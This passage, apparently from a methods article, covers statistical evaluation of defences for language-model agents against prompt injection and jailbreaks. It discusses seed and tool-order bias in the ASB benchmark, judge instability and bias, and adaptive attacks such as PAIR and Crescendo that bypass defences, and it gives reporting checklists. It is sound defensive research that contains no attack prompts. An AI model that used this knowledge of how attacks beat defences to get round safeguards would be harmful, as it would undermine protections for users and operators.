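Sorting the tools by name removes the effect of the seed but introduces a bias. ASB's attacker tools all have capitalised names, and its harmless tools have lower-case names. Computers usually sort capitals first, so the attacker tool goes to the top of the list. For Llama-3.1-8B, 193 of the 400 attacks succeeded with the sorted list and 118 with the reversed one, a difference of 19 percentage points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The difference is real, but it comes from the order of the tools, since the agent and the attack were identical and there was no defence.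 If the defended version happened to list the tools in reverse order, a researcher using the same test would credit the defence with the whole reduction.

Small effects are easier to get wrong. The sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, seemed to lower Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by 4.5 points under one hash seed and by 1.8 points under another. A researcher who fixed the seed and repeated the experiment would get the same figure every time and might think it was precise. The paper that introduced ASB reports 39 effects of prompt-based defences, each from a single measurement, and 32 of them are no larger than 5 points. It used different models, so nobody knows how much the seed affected those results.

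### A test for large effects and a test for small ones

Bounite and Iklassov's framework, TARE (Testing Attribution of Reported Effects), includes a margin test of whether such details could explain a result. The researcher runs the defended and undefended agents under two seeds each and counts how many verdicts change between seeds for each agent. With Llama-3.1-8B and the sandwich defence, 59 of 400 verdicts changed without the defence and 44 with it. The margin is the sum of these, 103/400, or 25.8 points. The defence passes only if its effect is larger than the margin under both seeds.

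Each changed verdict moves an ASR by one case, so these 103 changes can shift the gap by at most 25.8 points, even if they all work against the defence. An effect larger than this margin keeps its direction under any seed that changes no more verdicts than the measured seeds did, even one picked to make the defence look good.

The researchers applied the test to three defences on six agents. Besides the sandwich defence, they tested instructional prevention, which adds a warning to the task, and delimiters, which put markers around it. Five of the 18 combinations of defence and agent passed. The table shows those five and two that failed.

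| Defence | Agent | Change in ASR under two seeds, in points | Margin | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional prevention | Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2 and −25.1 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Instructional prevention | Llama-3.1-8B | −23.0 and −21.2 | 20.2 | Yes |
| Instructional prevention | Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0 and −8.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Delimiters | Qwen3.5-9B | −8.2 and −8.5 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Delimiters | Qwen3-8B | +18.0 and +20.5 | 8.0 | Yes, but the ASR rose |
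| Sandwich | Qwen3-32B | −18.5 and −16.0 | 21.0 | No |
| Sandwich | Llama-3.1-8B | −4.5 and −1.8 | 25.8 | No |

The result for Qwen3-32B shows how cautious the margin test is. Without a defence, this agent's ASR varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds, so the seed is very unlikely to explain a drop of 16 points or more. The combination still fails because the test assumes that every changed verdict might have gone against the defence. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that a defence has no effect.

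For smaller effects, TARE has a randomisation test, a kind of permutation test. It replaces ASB's tool order with a random order for each case, which depends on a key that the researcher draws and records. With the key fixed, changing the hash seed did not change any verdict for any of the seven agents.

Suppose the researcher does six runs with the defence and six without, each with its own key. If the defence does nothing, the labels "defended" and "undefended" are arbitrary, and all 924 ways of assigning them to the twelve runs are equally likely. The p-value is the share of those assignments that give a gap at least as large as the observed one. In simulations with an artificial 3-point effect on Llama-3.1-8B, this test detected the effect every time, while McNemar's test on one run per condition detected it 29.5% of the time.

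A matched version uses the same keys with and without the defence, then tests the differences between the paired runs. Bounite and Iklassov used it to recheck the sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B, with eight new keys and a plan fixed in advance. The ASR was lower with the defence under all eight keys, by an average of 4.8 points (p = 0.016 after Holm's correction for two comparisons), so the effect that had failed the margin test was probably real.

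The margin test supports the claim that the observed seed effects are too small to have reversed the direction of the result. A seed that changes more verdicts could still reverse it, as could a detail that nobody varied. The randomisation test supports a claim about the average ASR over random tool orders, provided that the researcher drew the keys at random and otherwise treated both conditions alike. Both claims apply only to the 400 cases and the server tested. On another benchmark, two copies of a server with identical settings disagreed on 116 of 397 verdicts.

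### A lower ASR without a safer agent

Even a defence that passes the margin test may not have made the agent much safer. Mistral-Nemo-12B called at least one tool in 94.6% of cases without a defence, but in only 40.8% with instructional prevention. In 76 of the 110 attacks that the defence stopped, the agent called no tools, so it could not obey the attacker. In the cases where it still called a tool, the ASR fell from 32.8% to 11.9%, so the defence provided some protection.

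Delimiters showed no sign of such protection on Qwen3.5-9B. The agent acted much less often, and when it did act, the attack succeeded about as often as before. Llama-3.1-8B also became less useful under instructional prevention, completing 17% of its ordinary tasks instead of 50.5%. ASR alone would not show that Qwen acted less often or that Llama completed fewer ordinary tasks.

Failed requests can also look like successful defence. ASB has only two verdicts, so it counts a request that never reached the model as a stopped attack. Bounite and Iklassov discovered this by accident. ASB opens each conversation with two system messages, which Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B do not accept. In four runs meant to test delimiters, the software rejected all 400 requests, and ASB reported an ASR of 0% each time. Without a defence, 79 of 400 attacks succeeded against Qwen3.5-9B. Fisher's exact test comparing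 79 successes with 0 would give a p-value below 10⁻²⁰, although no attack had reached the defended model. After the researchers fixed the fault, delimiters lowered the ASR by about 8 points.

A partial failure is harder to notice. Mistral-Nemo-12B rejected 64 to 71 requests with delimiters and 4 without. The ASRs in ASB were almost equal, at 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the ASR rose from 30.3% without delimiters to 35.6% with them, so delimiters may have made this agent more vulnerable. TARE marks failed requests as inconclusive and reports their number.

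### How stable are the judge's verdicts?

ASB needs no judge to interpret the agent's answers, because a program can check whether the agent called the attacker tool. Jailbreak tests usually need a judge, and *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, Qualcomm, 2026) measured how much the results depend on the judge's settings. The paper used four jailbreak attacks, five target models and, as judges, two versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to label text as safe or harmful.

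Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, to count an attack as successful lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt for another, the ASR fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success. The drop in ASR shows that the verdicts were unstable, but it doesn't show which ASR is closer to the truth, because the ten-verdict rule is stricter by design. If a judge labels a harmful response correctly 95% of the time and its verdicts are independent, all ten verdicts will be correct only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the stricter rule would miss about 40% of harmful responses. Averaging the ten verdicts would reduce the noise without changing what the ASR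 measures.

The judge's temperature had an even larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points. The ASR fell most, from 86% to 32%, for Crescendo, an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several messages. According to the paper's introduction, a higher judge temperature inflates the ASR, but the results show the opposite. The 54-point drop occurred under the ten-verdict rule, which becomes harder to satisfy as the verdicts become more random, so an ordinary ASR based on single verdicts might not change as much.

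Seeds seemed to matter less, with a spread of at most 20 points for most combinations, although one reached 50 points. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that researchers need not report the attack seed when they only want to rank attacks. But ten prompts are too few to show that seeds are unimportant, since one changed outcome moved the ASR by 10 points. An appendix also gives the sample size for the confidence intervals as 1,000 prompts with five seeds each, which does not match the ten prompts used in this analysis.

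At temperature zero, one verdict and ten verdicts gave the same ASR. The judge is therefore consistent, but it may still repeat the same errors. Schwinn and colleagues found in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) that judges were no better than a coin flip on average. They did not examine how defences change the responses, for example by paraphrasing text, but they warn that such changes may make judges even less reliable.

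### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and they must be valid measurements of those quantities. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in a rate, but it does not show whether either condition holds.

An ASR based on one verdict and an ASR based on ten fail the first condition, as do ASRs based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues use 160 prompts from a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks to show how much the number of attempts can matter. In that comparison, sending each plain prompt once to Llama 2 7B gave an ASR of 31%, while the best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 attempts per prompt. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain prompt 50 times at a high temperature, at least one attempt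 succeeded for 83% of the prompts. They used a different judge, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent benefit may have come from the extra attempts.

They recommend that researchers define three things before testing: what counts as a successful attack, which harmful requests the results should represent, and what the attacker can do. Two defences are comparable if these definitions are the same for both.

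The second condition can fail because of the prompts. The 160 prompts were supposed to ask for things that AI companies prohibit, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A defence that refused all ten would have a lower ASR but would prevent little harm.

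### How a biased judge produces a significant difference

The second condition can also fail because the judge makes different errors with different defences. Let α be the true ASR. The judge's true-positive rate is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successful. The ASR that the judge will report on average is

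expected ASR = true-positive rate × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

A comparison can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the expected measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. It follows that the judge correctly labels 76% of real successes on the first system and 90% on the second, with false-positive rates of 16% and 30%.

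A defence can easily change the judge's error rates because it changes what the model writes. One defence might produce a one-line refusal, and another a long, safe answer that repeats words from the harmful request. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often wrongly classified a safe style of answer by Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

Suppose defences A and B both have a true ASR of 10%, and the judge recognises 90% of the real successes against each. Its false-positive rate is 2% for A and 8% for B. The expected ASRs are then

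A: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8%

B: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 16.2%

The 5.4-point gap comes entirely from the judge. The next table shows what happens as the number of independent trials increases, assuming the observed rates match the expected ones.

| Trials per defence | p-value | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | −4.0 to 14.8 | 20% |
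| 400 | 0.025 | 0.7 to 10.1 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 2.4 to 8.4 | 94% |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻²⁸ | 4.5 to 6.3 | practically 100% |

The true gap is zero, but larger experiments make it look more certain that A is better. The interval includes zero with 100 trials, but with 10,000 it is narrow and excludes zero. The test correctly detects a difference between the judge's verdicts on A and B, and the mistake is to treat this as a difference between the defences.

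False positives matter most for strong defences, because nearly all attacks on them fail and the judge can mistake any failure for a success. If the true ASR were 1% and the judge had the same error rates as for A, the expected measured ASR would be about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes would be false.

If the researcher knows the judge's error rates for each defence, the formula can be reversed:

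true ASR = (observed ASR − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

This gives 10% for both A and B. In practice, people have to estimate the error rates by checking some of the responses by hand. Detecting the difference between false-positive rates of 2% and 8% with 80% power would take about 200 failed attacks per defence. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. A single accuracy figure for the whole experiment would hide the problem in this example.

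### The average attack and the strongest attack

A comparison with a perfect judge and test program can still mislead if the attacks are weak. Suppose researchers test two defences, A and B, against the same five attacks. Each attack succeeds 20% of the time against A. Four never succeed against B, but the fifth succeeds 80% of the time. The average ASR is 20% for A and 16% for B. With 1,000 independent trials per attack and defence, the difference has a p-value below one in a million. But an attacker who finds the fifth attack will use only that one and succeed four times as often against B as against A.

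An average ASR also doesn't show whether different attacks work on the same prompts. Two attacks that each succeed on 40% of the prompts have an average ASR of 40%. An attacker who can try both will succeed on 40% of the prompts if the attacks work on the same ones, but on 80% if they have no successful prompts in common. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) therefore recommends finding the most successful attack for each test case before averaging over the cases.

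More random testing is not a good way to find the strongest attack. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who knows how the system works might find one directly. The rule of three has the same limitation. Its bound covers only attacks drawn the same way as the tested ones, and attackers don't choose theirs at random from a researcher's list.

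A dispute over DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks on image classifiers and defences against them, illustrates several of these problems. Ling and colleagues presented it at a security conference in 2019. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, objected that DEEPSEC created altered images by attacking an undefended model and then reused them against the defended ones, so the attacks were never aimed at the defences. DEEPSEC also ranked the defences by their average performance. On one set of images it ranked a defence called NAT first, although stronger attacks had already shown that NAT was less robust than a competing defence.

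Some of the averages combined results for attackers with different abilities, such as one who could change every pixel slightly and one who could change a few pixels a lot. Carlini points out that a "60% robustness" score of this kind describes an attacker who picks a set of abilities at random and then picks an attack at random, which no real attacker would do.

DEEPSEC also reported no measure of variation. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM, a simple one-step attack, 16 times and found a mean ASR of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If another attack varied as much, the gap between one run of each would have a standard error of about 9.6 points, so a gap of less than about 19 points would not be significant. Carlini concluded that many of DEEPSEC's comparisons would not be significant.

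But that variation was smaller than the error caused by DEEPSEC's faulty implementation of FGSM. Carlini's version had an ASR of 66% on the same model, about five standard deviations above the mean for DEEPSEC's version. Running the faulty version thousands of times would have given a very precise estimate of its mean ASR, but would not have corrected the error.

Two other results should have been warning signs. An attack called LLC appeared stronger than ILLC, which repeats LLC's single step many times and had done much better in earlier work. DEEPSEC computed LLC's 39% attack success rate from only the 134 of 1,000 images that had already fooled the undefended model, but computed ILLC's 16.3% from all 1,000. In another table, an attacker allowed to make larger changes to the images did worse than one limited to smaller changes. The first attacker could have made the same small changes,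 so this result suggests a fault in the attack, which a significance test would not reveal.

### Adaptive attacks

By 2020, most researchers who proposed defences for image classifiers also tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all had already faced an adaptive attack, but known techniques defeated all thirteen at least partly. Many of the original attacks came from earlier work on other defences and had not been adapted enough to the new one.

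Tramèr and colleagues argue that the original tests were too weak to show whether these defences worked, though they do not claim that the ideas behind the defences are worthless. They also argue that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. An adaptive attack is therefore not necessarily a strong test. A failed attack may mean that the defence is good, or that the researcher didn't find its weakness.

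*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that adaptive attacks had bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, with ASRs above 90% for most, although the majority had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations. The original figures could have been accurate for the attacks used. A narrow confidence interval around such a figure would not have shown that the defence was vulnerable to the later attacks, because it was calculated from a different set of attacks.

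### What fixed attacks are still good for

Despite these failures, fixed attacks are still useful for regression testing, in which a developer runs the same recorded attacks before and after changing a defence to see whether it now lets through something it used to stop. The attacks needn't be the strongest possible, because the test is meant to detect a change in behaviour. Using identical attacks also makes a paired comparison possible.

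Fixed attacks can also support claims about those attacks alone. A researcher can say that defence B stopped more of these 200 recorded attacks than defence A, and a paired test can show whether that difference is likely to persist with new seeds. Carlini similarly allowed that DEEPSEC's results could show how well attacks on an undefended model carry over to defended ones, though not how the defences would cope with an attacker who targeted them.

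A well-known attack's success against a defence is more informative than its failure. If the attack succeeds 60% of the time, a stronger attacker can do at least as well by using the same attack, but if it fails, a different one may still succeed. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and consider tests of it to be of very limited use in judging a new defence.

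That assessment seems right for claims about security, but a fixed set is more practical than adaptive attacks for comparing two defences, because both defences face the same attacks. Adaptive attacks depend on the skill and effort of the people who design them, so a defence may look better because its attackers had less time or fewer ideas. A fixed set may still match one defence's weaknesses better than the other's. It also becomes less informative if developers use it to improve their defences, because a lower ASR may then show only that the defences stop those particular attacks.

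## How should a comparison be planned, analysed and reported?

Suppose a company protects its chatbot with defence A, a trained filter that blocks suspicious prompts, and is considering replacing it with a new filter, defence B. Its researcher has 100 attack prompts, each built from a different template. Training the same filter with different random seeds produces copies that behave differently, so the researcher plans to test several copies of each defence. There will be five copies of A but only three of B, because B takes longer to train. The researcher will try every prompt once on every copy, for a total of 800 attack trials.

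### Decisions to make before the runs

The researcher writes down five decisions before seeing any results.

| Decision | In this comparison |
|---|---|
| Claim | B has a lower ASR than A on new prompts of the same kind and for newly trained copies |
| Independent units | Prompts (100) and trained copies (5 of A, 3 of B) |
| Main comparison | Average ASR of A minus average ASR of B, with a 95% interval |
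| Smallest difference that matters | 5 percentage points, because B slows the chatbot down |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 800 trials, whatever they show; repeat a crashed trial once, then count it as missing |

Planning should start with the claim, because the claim determines which units are independent. The smallest difference that matters depends on a judgement about consequences, so no statistical formula can supply it. Some defence papers already fix part of their plan in advance. For example, *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), which adds defences to a system layer by layer, states three hypotheses that were fixed before any results were observed.

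The researcher can now check whether the planned experiment is large enough. Suppose earlier tests suggest that the difference between the defences has a standard deviation of about 0.40 from prompt to prompt, and that copies of the same filter differ by about 4 points. Using a formula explained below, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points. For 80% power, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 14 points. Detecting a 5-point gap with the same power would take about 1,000 prompts and 20 trained copies of each defence.

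The company can't afford that, so the plan should state that the experiment can confirm a large improvement but probably not a small one. Adding only more prompts also has limits. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), 95% intervals for attack success rates and similar measures still extended 5.5 to 6.9 points on either side with 200 cases.

### A permutation test by hand

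The researcher first runs a pilot with six other prompts, using each to attack one copy of A and one copy of B five times.

| Prompt | Successes against A | Successes against B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **15 of 30** | **4 of 30** | **11** |

A permutation test measures how often random labels would produce a gap this large. If the two filters behaved alike on every prompt, it would be a matter of chance which column of results was labelled A. Swapping the labels on one prompt reverses the sign of that prompt's difference and does not affect the others. The labels on each of the six prompts can be swapped or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely sets of labels.

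The two-sided p-value is the share of the 64 sets whose total is at least as far from zero as 11. Ignoring signs, the differences add up to 13, and making a difference negative lowers the total by twice its size, so the total is 11 or more only if the sizes of the negative differences add up to 1 or less. This happens in three sets: when no difference is negative, when only prompt 5's is, and when only prompt 6's is. Reversing every sign in these sets gives the three with totals of −11 or less. The p-value is therefore 6/64, or 0.094.

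Fisher's exact test on 15 of 30 against 4 of 30 would give a p-value of 0.005, because it treats the five attempts with the same prompt as independent, whereas the permutation test keeps them together.

The test allows some prompts to vary more than others, but it assumes that the prompts are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, swapping the labels within a prompt would not change the probabilities of the results. This is stronger than assuming equal averages. If two filters had the same average ASR on a prompt but one varied more, the test would no longer be exact. The same problem arises if one defence's rate averages five copies and the other's averages three.

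The number of prompts limits how small the p-value can be, as in a sign test, so six prompts can't give one below 0.031. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) used a permutation test to compare methods that help language models write secure code. It recorded 2,705 attempts, but the test's unit of analysis was the programming task, and there were few tasks. The smallest p-value after Holm's correction was 0.125, so no comparison reached 0.05, and the paper emphasises effect sizes.

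With many prompts, there are too many sets of labels to list, so a program draws perhaps 10,000 of them at random and counts the extreme ones. The count includes the observed set so that the p-value is never zero.

### Prompts and seeds in one standard error

The main experiment gives these results:

| Defence | Successful attacks on each copy, of 100 | Average ASR | Standard deviation across copies |
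|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 36, 25, 33, 26 | 30% | 4.6 points |
| B | 17, 27, 16 | 20% | 6.1 points |

For each prompt, the researcher also subtracts B's success rate over its three copies from A's rate over its five. The 100 differences average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.40.

The claim covers new prompts and new copies, so the standard error has to include both. Quinn and Bent (2026), in *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes*, had the same problem in another field. They tested changes to a model that generates the possible shapes of proteins, training the basic model with five seeds and each changed version with three, and scored every version on the same proteins. Their formula adds a paired term for the proteins to the two terms of Welch's test for the seeds. With n prompts in place of proteins, and k copies of each defence, it is

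SE² = S_d²/n + S_A²/k_A + S_B²/k_B

S_d² is the variance of the differences between prompts, and S_A² and S_B² are the variances of the ASR between copies. The degrees of freedom follow Welch's pattern with a third term:

SE⁴ / [ (S_d²/n)²/(n − 1) + (S_A²/k_A)²/(k_A − 1) + (S_B²/k_B)²/(k_B − 1) ]

Quinn and Bent apply the formula to logarithms of error scores. Plain rates are better here because an ASR can be zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

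In the example, the prompts contribute 0.00160 to the variance, the copies of A 0.00043 and the copies of B 0.00123. The total is 0.00326, and its square root gives a standard error of 5.7 points. The next table compares this with two analyses that leave something out.

| Variation included | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 4.0 points | 99 | 2 to 18 points | 0.014 |
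| Copies only (Welch's test) | 4.1 points | 3.4 | −2 to 22 points | 0.08 |
| Prompts and copies | 5.7 points | 12.8 | −2 to 22 points | 0.10 |

A researcher who ignored the training seeds would report a significant improvement. That result would be correct for the eight copies tested, but the claim was about copies the company has not trained yet. The last two intervals are almost the same because the prompts increase the standard error but also the degrees of freedom.

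The formula counts the random variation in individual trials twice, once in the differences between prompts and again in the differences between copies, so its interval is a little too wide. The larger weakness is that three copies give a very rough estimate of B's variance.

A permutation test can check the result for the copies. There are 56 ways to choose which three of the eight copies are labelled B, and four of them produce a gap of at least 10 points in either direction. That gives p = 4/56, or about 0.07, close to the 0.08 from Welch's test.

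Quinn and Bent call a change negligible if the whole interval lies within ±5%, and unresolved if the interval includes zero but extends beyond that band. One version of their model had 12% more error on a group of 34 proteins, a change they call unresolved. They also divided the five seeds of the basic model into groups of three and two and compared the groups as if they were different models. No comparison came out as better or worse. Defence researchers could easily copy this check, though with so few seeds it would detect only a large fault.

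With a band of ±5 points, the company's result is unresolved too. B may be much better than A or slightly worse. Under the stopping rule, the company can't keep training more copies until the p-value falls below 0.05, but it can use the results to plan a new experiment. If the variances stayed the same, using 400 prompts instead of 100 would narrow the interval only from about ±12 points to ±11.5, while training ten copies of B instead of three would narrow it to about ±10.

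### Models of every trial

The methods so far reduce the data to averages. A mixed-effects logistic model uses every success and failure, and estimates the variation between prompts and between copies at the same time. It works with the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For prompt i and copy j, with x = 0 for defence A and x = 1 for B,

log(odds of success) = α + βx + uᵢ + wᵢx + vⱼ

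α sets the general level of attack success against A, and β is the effect of using B. The other terms describe how far a prompt or copy departs from the typical one. A prompt with a high uᵢ succeeds often against both defences, wᵢ allows B to help more on some prompts than on others, and a copy with a high vⱼ is weaker than the typical copy. The model treats these departures as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, and the software estimates the spread of each distribution.

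A β of −0.54 multiplies the odds by 0.58, which would lower a 30% chance of success to 20%, and a 5% chance to about 3%. To get the gap in average ASR, the researcher has to average the chances across all prompts for each defence. The term wᵢ is easy to forget. A model without it assumes that B changes the odds by the same factor for every prompt, so its interval can be too narrow for a claim about new prompts.

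Such a model can handle missing trials, unequal numbers of attempts and further levels such as templates or attack methods. But three copies of one defence and five of another give little information about the variation between seeds. The software often estimates the variation between copies as exactly zero when it is only small or hard to detect, and then treats the copies as identical. Many programs also compute p-values from the normal curve, which makes them too small with so few copies. If no attack succeeds against B, the estimate of β tends to minus infinity.

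A Bayesian hierarchical model can use the same equation and adds a prior for each unknown quantity. If θ stands for α, β and all the departures, and σ for the widths of the normal curves, then

P(θ, σ given the data) ∝ P(data given θ) × P(θ given σ) × P(σ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Combinations of θ and σ receive more probability if they fit the data and were plausible beforehand. The model gives a distribution for the gap, which the company could use to calculate the probability that B is better by at least 5 points. That probability is closer to what the company wants to know than a p-value is. The model also gives finite estimates after zero successes, if the priors rule out implausibly large effects.

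With three copies of B, the prior for the variation between copies strongly affects the result. A prior that kept this variation near zero would give an interval much like the one in the "prompts only" row above, which excludes zero, but a wide prior could give an interval that includes zero. Researchers should repeat the analysis under two or three reasonable priors and report all the results. If the conclusion changes with the prior, they need more copies.

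### Which method suits which data

| Data and claim | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs or trained copies, a roughly continuous score, about ten or more runs per defence | Welch's t-test | Covers only what varied between the runs |
| One outcome per prompt, different prompts for each defence | Barnard's or Boschloo's test, with Newcombe's interval | Prompts must be independent |
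| One outcome per prompt, same prompts for both defences | McNemar's test | Uses only prompts on which the defences differ |
| Several outcomes per prompt, same prompts, one copy of each defence | Permutation test within prompts; paired t-test on prompt rates if there are many prompts | Does not cover new copies |
| Same prompts, a few copies of each defence | Two-source standard error | Rough with three copies |
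| Many prompts, templates and copies, or missing trials | Mixed-effects or hierarchical model | Needs many units at each level, or a defensible prior |
| No successes against a defence | Wilson or exact interval | Covers only attacks like those tested |

Welch's test would be a good choice if the company trained 12 copies of each filter, measured each copy's ASR on the same 500 prompts, and got rates between 20% and 60%. Each rate would average many outcomes, the training seeds would be independent, and one filter's rates could vary more between copies than the other's. The claim being tested would be that new copies of B do better on those 500 prompts. No other method in the table would suit that claim better, and readers could check the result from two means, two standard deviations and two counts.

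### What researchers do in practice

*A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) examined how often software researchers follow such advice. Of 107 papers from 2009, 16 used randomised algorithms. Half of those 16 relied on a single run for at least some results, and only six had 30 runs or more. Five included a statistical test or model, and none reported a standardised effect size.

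They recommend the Mann-Whitney test over Welch's, and their argument applies to a common measure of defences, the number of attempts an attacker needs. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, this number is usually modest but occasionally very large. They imagine a second method whose results are normally distributed with the same variance and a mean 15% lower. With a million runs, a t-test would favour the second method as needing fewer attempts, and the Mann-Whitney test would favour the first. Both results would be correct, because the second method has the lower mean but the first usually finishes sooner. The better test therefore depends on whether the claim is about the average number of attempts or about which defence attackers usually break first.

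Fuzzing is a closer parallel to attack trials. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of partly random inputs to try to make it crash. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen papers did not state the number of trials, and 12 of the 15 with several trials gave no measure of variation.

Klees and colleagues showed that this matters when they compared the fuzzer AFL with its rival AFLFast. On one program, a single run of each found just over 1,200 crashing inputs for AFL and about 800 for AFLFast, but the medians over 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. On another program, AFLFast's median was 51 crashes and AFL's was 39, but the difference was not significant even with 30 runs of 24 hours each. In a third comparison, AFLFast was significantly better after six hours and AFL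 after 24. A defence could likewise look better or worse depending on the attack budget, which is a reason to fix the budget in the plan.

Their paper became the standard guide for fuzzing, but many researchers did not follow it. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, identified 289 fuzzing papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and reviewed 150 of them in detail:

| Practice | Share of the 150 papers |
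|---|---|
| No statistical test | 63% |
| No measure of uncertainty | 73% |
| Fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment | 55% |
| Mann-Whitney test with five trials or fewer | 15% |
| No measure of effect size | 88% |

They advise at least ten trials and a robust test. Their criticism of the 15% of papers is fully justified only for those with three or fewer trials per fuzzer, since the Mann-Whitney test can reach significance at the 0.05 level with four.

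Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, draws on 151 works to describe eleven families of research methods, each with ordered steps and a reporting checklist. Le's main example is a contradiction between studies of programs that detect network intrusions. One study ranks a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) above two kinds of neural network, with 99.9% accuracy against 98%. Two others each rank a different kind of neural network first. A significance test within each study would not have resolved the conflict, which Le attributes to differences in evaluation design that are known to change accuracy by more than the gaps between the methods.

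There appears to be no count from 2025 or 2026 of how many AI defence papers report uncertainty. The nearest is the review by Machado and colleagues, which covers safety evaluation in general. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that statistical testing was rare. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

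*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot count of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, one met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. One person coded all ten, and the 95% interval for the share of papers citing an independent check is 0% to 28%. A larger sample of at least 30 papers is under way. These counts suggest that defence papers often fail to report uncertainty too, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage do.

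Conference checklists do not ensure that papers report error bars. Under the checklist reproduced in *MetaDefense* (2025), researchers should state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) responds to the same checklist that it has no error bars but tests a wide range of attacks and settings. Testing a wide range of attacks is valuable, but it doesn't show how much any of the results would change if the experiment were repeated.

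### What a report should contain

The right-hand column below gives the reason for each item, and the middle column shows what the company's researcher might write.

| Item | In the invented comparison | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome for every prompt and seed | A file of 800 successes and failures | Readers can use another unit or test, and can see whether a few prompts produce the whole gap |
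| Number of units at each level | 100 prompts, each from its own template; 5 copies of A and 3 of B; one trial per pair | "800 trials" alone suggests too much precision |
| Excluded and repeated runs | Two trials crashed and ran normally when repeated | Missing trials can favour one defence |
| Exact test | Two-sided, two-source standard error, 12.8 degrees of freedom | "A t-test" can mean several calculations |
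| Effect with interval | 10 points, 95% interval −2 to 22 | Shows the size of the gap and its uncertainty |
| All comparisons made | One main comparison and three exploratory ones, by type of attack | Readers can correct for the number of tests |
| Judge | Model version, instructions, temperature, and error rates for each defence | The judge can create or hide a gap |
| Code and versions | Test program, settings and exact model names | Others can repeat the experiment and find undocumented advantages |

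Several papers from 2026 show that these items need little space. *ShallowDefend* (2026), on attacks spread over several messages, gives the number of dialogues in each test suite and a 95% interval for every result. It also notes that one result uses 300 dialogues instead of 537. *PACE* (2026), on agents that use tools, reports its main adaptive-attack result as a count with a Wilson interval. It tested the parts of its defence in one run with a single seed, so it makes no claim about other seeds. It omits results that exceed a 5% ceiling from its main table but reports them in an appendix, along with the causes of failure.

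*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) uses intervals and McNemar's test, and also repeats the whole experiment on datasets generated under ten seeds, which left the ranking of the defences unchanged. If a test program gives identical results every time, a report can follow *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, which gives the bare count and states that ten repetitions agreed. That paper then rewords the attacks to introduce some variation.

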